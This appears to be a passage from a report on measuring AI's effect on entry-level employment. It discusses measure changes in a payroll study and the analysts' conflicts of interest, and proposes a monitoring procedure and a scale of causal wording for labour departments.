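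For the July 2025 data, the within-firm measure gave 13% and the unadjusted gap was 15%, so two of the six points between 13% and 19% come from switching measures rather than from change over time. Between the November 2025 and August 2026 versions, the economists also changed how they link occupation codes to exposure scores and how they fill in missing codes. The new within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but they depend more on how the economists set up the regression. The 15% and 19% figures are comparable only if the economists processed both sets of data in the same way.

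The June dashboard used yet another measure, the annual growth in young workers' employment since ChatGPT's release. Employment had fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over the 41 months to April 2026, these rates compound to a shortfall of about 18% in the most exposed occupations. A reader who saw 3.8% in June and 19% in August could have thought the gap had grown fivefold when it was much the same.

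Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the unadjusted gap because it requires no modelling choices. They still have to decide which occupations to group together and which month to start from. But they disclose the change, and their within-firm estimates do vary with the sample, so their reason is fair. Publishing both measures for the same months would help readers judge the switch.

### Who employs the analysts

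Analysts on both sides of the dispute have employers or data suppliers with a stake in it. The economists who blame interest rates for most of the slump in entry-level hiring work for Google, which sells AI. The Economic Innovation Group published their paper. Goldschlag, who wrote the group's essay on measurement, also co-wrote a study that found little difference in employment outcomes by AI exposure. The Stanford lab depends on ADP for its data. Anthropic produces both a chatbot and one of the main measures of exposure to it. Challenger sells services to employers that are cutting staff.

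It is hard to predict which way these interests might bias research. An AI company might welcome evidence that its product replaces workers, because customers would pay for a product that does, or evidence that it doesn't, because lawmakers might then regulate the company less. The researchers also help one another. The Google economists suggested the interest-rate test in the payroll study, and Lambert and Schindler, who attribute much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work, supplied data for another test.

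It matters whether outsiders can repeat a monitor's analysis. ADP's individual records are not public, and Goldschlag warns that a private company can stop publishing statistics when they are no longer profitable. A monitor should name the analysts' employer and the data's owner beside each figure, and include at least one source that anyone can check.

### A monthly procedure

A state labour department that wants to track AI's effect on young workers should write down the outcome, the groups and the comparison before looking at employment data. For example, it could compare employment and hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with the other three fifths, starting in November 2022. The plan should include hiring because hiring falls before total employment does.

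The plan should also name one version of one exposure score, because a new release can move an occupation into a different group even if the job hasn't changed. For example, the first release of the Anthropic index that the payroll study used covers only conversations with the consumer chatbot, while later releases add traffic from business software.

The department can still look at other groups, but it should label those results as exploratory. It could set aside half the firms at the start and use them only to check patterns it finds in the other half. Standard errors in each half would be about 40% larger than in the full sample.

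Each month, after removing the effects of ageing and of the January population revision, the department should run its analysis with placebo dates, false start dates for AI's arrival. In the payroll data, the relative position of exposed jobs fell by about 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, so a monitor that assumed AI arrived in mid-2020 would have reported a large effect before ChatGPT was released. Mid-2020 was the peak of a boom, so using it as the only placebo date would be unfair. The department should run the analysis with every possible start date and publish where the estimated effect for the real date ranks.

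The monitor should also publish the smallest effect it could reliably detect, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For young workers in the most exposed jobs, the payroll study's standard error of 3.6 points gives a threshold of about 10 points, and controlling for education raises that to 15. The monitor should report a separate standard error for the change since the previous month, because a gap can be well established even when this month's increase in it is noise.

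Keeping data vintages means saving the data, exposure scores and code behind every published figure. This lets the department tell real changes from revisions.

| Step | Gap |
|---|---|
| Last month's published figure | 15.0% |
| Same months, with revised exposure scores | 13.8% |
| Revised scores, with one more month of data | 14.2% |

The published gap fell from 15.0% to 14.2%, but on consistent scores it widened by 0.4 points. If the department changes its main measure, it should publish the old and new measures together for at least a year.

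Finally, the department should give AI's share of a trend only as a range. Suppose young people's employment fell by 12 points, and the estimated effect of AI is 8 points without a control for education and 4 points with one. AI's share is then between 33% and 67%. If each estimate also has a margin of error of 3 points, the range widens to between 8% and 92%. This range accurately describes the evidence, even if it looks unhelpful. The department should also list the rival causes it did not test, since they could push the true share outside the range.

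### From "moves together with" to "caused"

A fixed scale of wording keeps a press release from claiming more than the analysis supports. Each row of this scale requires stronger evidence than the row above it.

| Permitted wording | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "Employers say AI was the reason" | A count of their statements, with where they made them |
| "Employment moves together with AI exposure" | A comparison fixed in advance, with a gap too large to be chance after correcting for the number of tests |
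| "Interest rates do not explain the gap" | The gap survives a control that measures interest-rate sensitivity well (and likewise for any other named cause) |
| "The gap is consistent with an effect of AI" | No placebo date gives a gap as large, and the pattern fits a prediction that the main rival causes do not share |
| "AI probably contributed" | A comparison based on actual use of AI, such as a staggered rollout, agrees, and so does a second dataset |
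| "AI caused a loss of between X and Y in this group" | Access to AI was random or nearly so, the interval excludes zero, and AI did not affect the comparison group |
| "AI caused between X% and Y% of the national change" | All of the above, plus estimates of spillovers and of the other large causes |

The Stanford lab's June note mostly stays within the second row, describing young workers' employment trends as "noticeably correlated with AI exposure". Fortune's report on the same dashboard called the gap an effect, a claim that belongs several rows further down. Giella's headline says companies are admitting that AI is taking jobs, but a layoff notice can establish only what an employer said.

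Monitors rarely get beyond the fourth row, because most of them have no data on which firms use AI. Goldschlag recommends linking the Census Bureau's surveys of AI use to its employment records, which come out about nine months late. A monitor could then compare hiring at firms that do and don't use AI, every quarter and nationwide. Firms would still choose whether to adopt AI, so the comparison would need something like a staggered rollout before it could show that AI caused any difference in hiring.

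A claim that AI had no effect also requires an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. If a monitor with the payroll study's precision found no gap, it could report only that result and that it would probably have detected a gap of 10 points or more.
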